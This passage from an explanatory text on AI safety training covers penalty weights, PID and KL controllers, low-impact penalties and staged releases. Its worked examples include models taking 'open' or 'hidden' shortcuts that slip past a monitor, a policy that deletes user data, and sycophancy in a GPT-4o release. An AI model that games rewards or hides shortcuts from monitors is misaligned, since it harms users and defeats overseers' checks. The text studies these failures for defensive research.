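Limits can also make training swing between extremes. Suppose the developer caps the share of tasks the monitor flags at 5%, which allows the open shortcut on 10% of tasks. No fixed λ makes 10% the single best share. At λ = 0.4 every share scores equally well, and at any other value the best policy takes the shortcut always or never. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their three-place problem.

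In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. In a single run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, although the average over several runs looked stable.

Choosing at random between an honest policy and a dishonest one would meet the limit on average, but each task would get one extreme or the other. If one policy deletes a user's data whenever it runs, and the system picks it for 10% of tasks, a user with 20 tasks has an 88% chance of losing data. If a system picks a permissive policy half the time and a strict one otherwise, a user who repeats a dangerous request five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer.

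Better update rules can reduce the swings. Moskovitz and colleagues replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and prove that under idealised conditions the final policy then converges to a solution. Both the policy and the penalty weight must use this rule, because the two can keep cycling if only one does.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated λ as the output of a controller. The usual update responds to the sum of past violations, so λ can remain high long after costs have fallen. They made λ also respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising, a combination engineers call *PID control*. This greatly reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. In another simulated problem, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*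 (2023) found that PID control avoided the swings but earned far less reward than the best possible policy.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps λ fixed but penalises only the excess over the limit, subtracting λ · max(C − d, 0). With this penalty, any λ above 0.4 makes exactly 10% open shortcuts the best policy in the example with a 5% limit. The penalty is zero once the model meets the limit, so the developer can set λ well above that threshold without making the model decline tasks. To guarantee an excess below ε, λ must be at least R/ε, where R is the maximum reward, which gives 100 if R is 1 and ε is 0.01. In practice, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a moderate fixed weight and reports that this is enough to keep safety high. Its limit applies to the average, so a model could meet it and still fail on nearly every prompt of one rare kind.

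### Adjusting β towards a target KL

A controller can also choose the KL coefficient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) introduced one because models trained with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. After each update, the controller calculates the relative error

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

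and then changes the coefficient:

β ← β · (1 + K · e), with K = 0.1.

β rises when the KL is too high, which pulls the policy back, and falls when the KL is too low. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

Even a 2% change in β can be too much where the KL responds steeply to β. Suppose two outputs have log-probabilities under the reference policy that differ by L = 100. As β falls, the policy moves from the common output to the rare one, and its KL climbs from about 0 to about 100. Most of that climb happens while β is within 2% of the threshold on either side. Suppose the target is 50 and the KL is 60. The controller raises β by 2%, and the best policy's KL drops to 17. It then lowers β by 2%, and the KL goes back up to 61.

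In this example, the controller settles only if K is below about 0.04, but a smaller K also makes it slower to correct other kinds of drift. Real policies take time to respond to a new β, which adds to the overshoot. At a true jump, there may be no β that gives the target KL.

*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses PID control to keep the KL divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 per token. Its settings worked in two kinds of training at 8 billion parameters, but it advises retuning them for other model sizes.

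Behaviour can change even when the KL is steady. At *Pixelis*'s target of 0.15 per token, a 500-token answer has a total KL of 75. Changing the rate of open shortcuts from 2% to 98% adds only about 3.7 to the KL, and small changes elsewhere could offset that. Controllers that hold the KL near a target help make training runs comparable, but developers still have to measure the behaviour they care about.

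### Starting strict and relaxing

Another approach begins with a restriction so strong that the system does nothing, then relaxes it until the system first does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider this for an AI that maximises

u − μ · I,

where u measures success at its task, I measures its impact on the world, and μ is the weight on impact. They doubt that it is safe. A developer might lower μ a million times with no effect, and the next step might go straight past the safe range to dangerous behaviour. They also argue that there may be no safe range, because even the news that the AI had done something could have far-reaching effects.

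A small example shows when the first active policy is already harmful. Doing nothing has u = 0 and I = 0, a useful plan has u = 0.6 and I = 1, and a harmful plan has u = 1 and I > 1.

| Impact of the harmful plan | Values of μ where the useful plan is best | First plan to replace doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.044 to 0.6 | Useful |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Useful |
| 1.5 | None | Harmful |

When the harmful plan has an impact of 10, the developer can repeatedly halve μ and still find the useful plan. With an impact of 2, halving μ from 0.7 to 0.35 skips the useful plan. With an impact of 1.5, the useful plan lies in a dent in the Pareto front, so the developer can't find it however small the steps are.

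In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, TurnTrout (2020) replies with conditions that guarantee a safe range for μ. Suppose usefulness runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan, and the best and worst satisfactory plans differ in usefulness by at least 0.3. Then, after a satisfactory plan becomes best, μ can fall by at least another factor of three before a catastrophic plan becomes best. The developer needs only rough estimates of these quantities, not a list of every plan. The starting value of μ must also be safe, and μ = 1 is undefined until someone chooses a unit of impact. TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip.

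A developer could instead set a hard limit on impact and raise it slowly. In the last row of the table, the developer would reach the useful plan at a limit of 1, before the harmful plan becomes available at 1.5. TurnTrout still mainly favours the weight, because it tends to leave more room before catastrophic plans appear. In the first row, μ can fall by a factor of 13.5 while the useful plan remains best, but a limit could rise only by a factor of 10.

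These replies assume that the impact measure is accurate and that somebody can recognise a harmful plan. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that an AI may foresee long-term effects that people do not, so people could leave the safe range without noticing. For example, the hidden shortcut is the best policy even when λ is high enough that the model would decline tasks rather than work honestly. A developer lowering λ from such a value would see what looked like useful, honest work from the start.

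Turner and colleagues concluded from their gridworld sweep that one can "seemingly" relax the penalty until the agent becomes effective, but they trained separate agents at each weight. If developers instead keep training one model as they relax the restriction, hysteresis could keep it safe at a setting where a fresh model would misbehave, or keep it misbehaving after they reverse a step that went too far. Developers should therefore save a copy before each step and test fresh models at the final setting. Both this precaution and the case for relaxing restrictions on large models at all are inferred from toy systems.

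### Retesting and releasing in stages

After any change to the model, data or monitor, a developer can re-estimate g and p by running known shortcuts through the grader and the monitor. In the penalty example, this would reveal the new threshold of 0.6 before training began. This check takes few resources, but it cannot find unknown shortcuts. A training run with a somewhat weaker penalty gives a broader check. If the developer plans to use λ = 0.5 and the model misbehaves in a run at 0.35, the margin is too small.

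The same setting can also have a different effect after training conditions change. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compared ways of adding a KL penalty when training a coding agent. At β = 0.25, averaging the KL over tokens left training almost identical to training without a penalty. Summing it over tokens penalised long attempts much more than short ones, and training became unstable and stopped early. If new data makes a model's answers longer, a developer who sums the KL should retest β.

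A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users first. This randomly mixes the old and new policies, so it limits how many people a bad change reaches but not how badly it affects each of them. With 10 million conversations a day, releasing to 1% of users would expose about 100,000 conversations, and a one-in-10,000 failure would happen about ten times a day. The developer still has to recognise those failures. The small group that tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before launch seemed to like it, so user ratings alone would be a poor reason to expand the release. A developer should decide in advance which measurements would stop the release, and keep the old model ready to restore.
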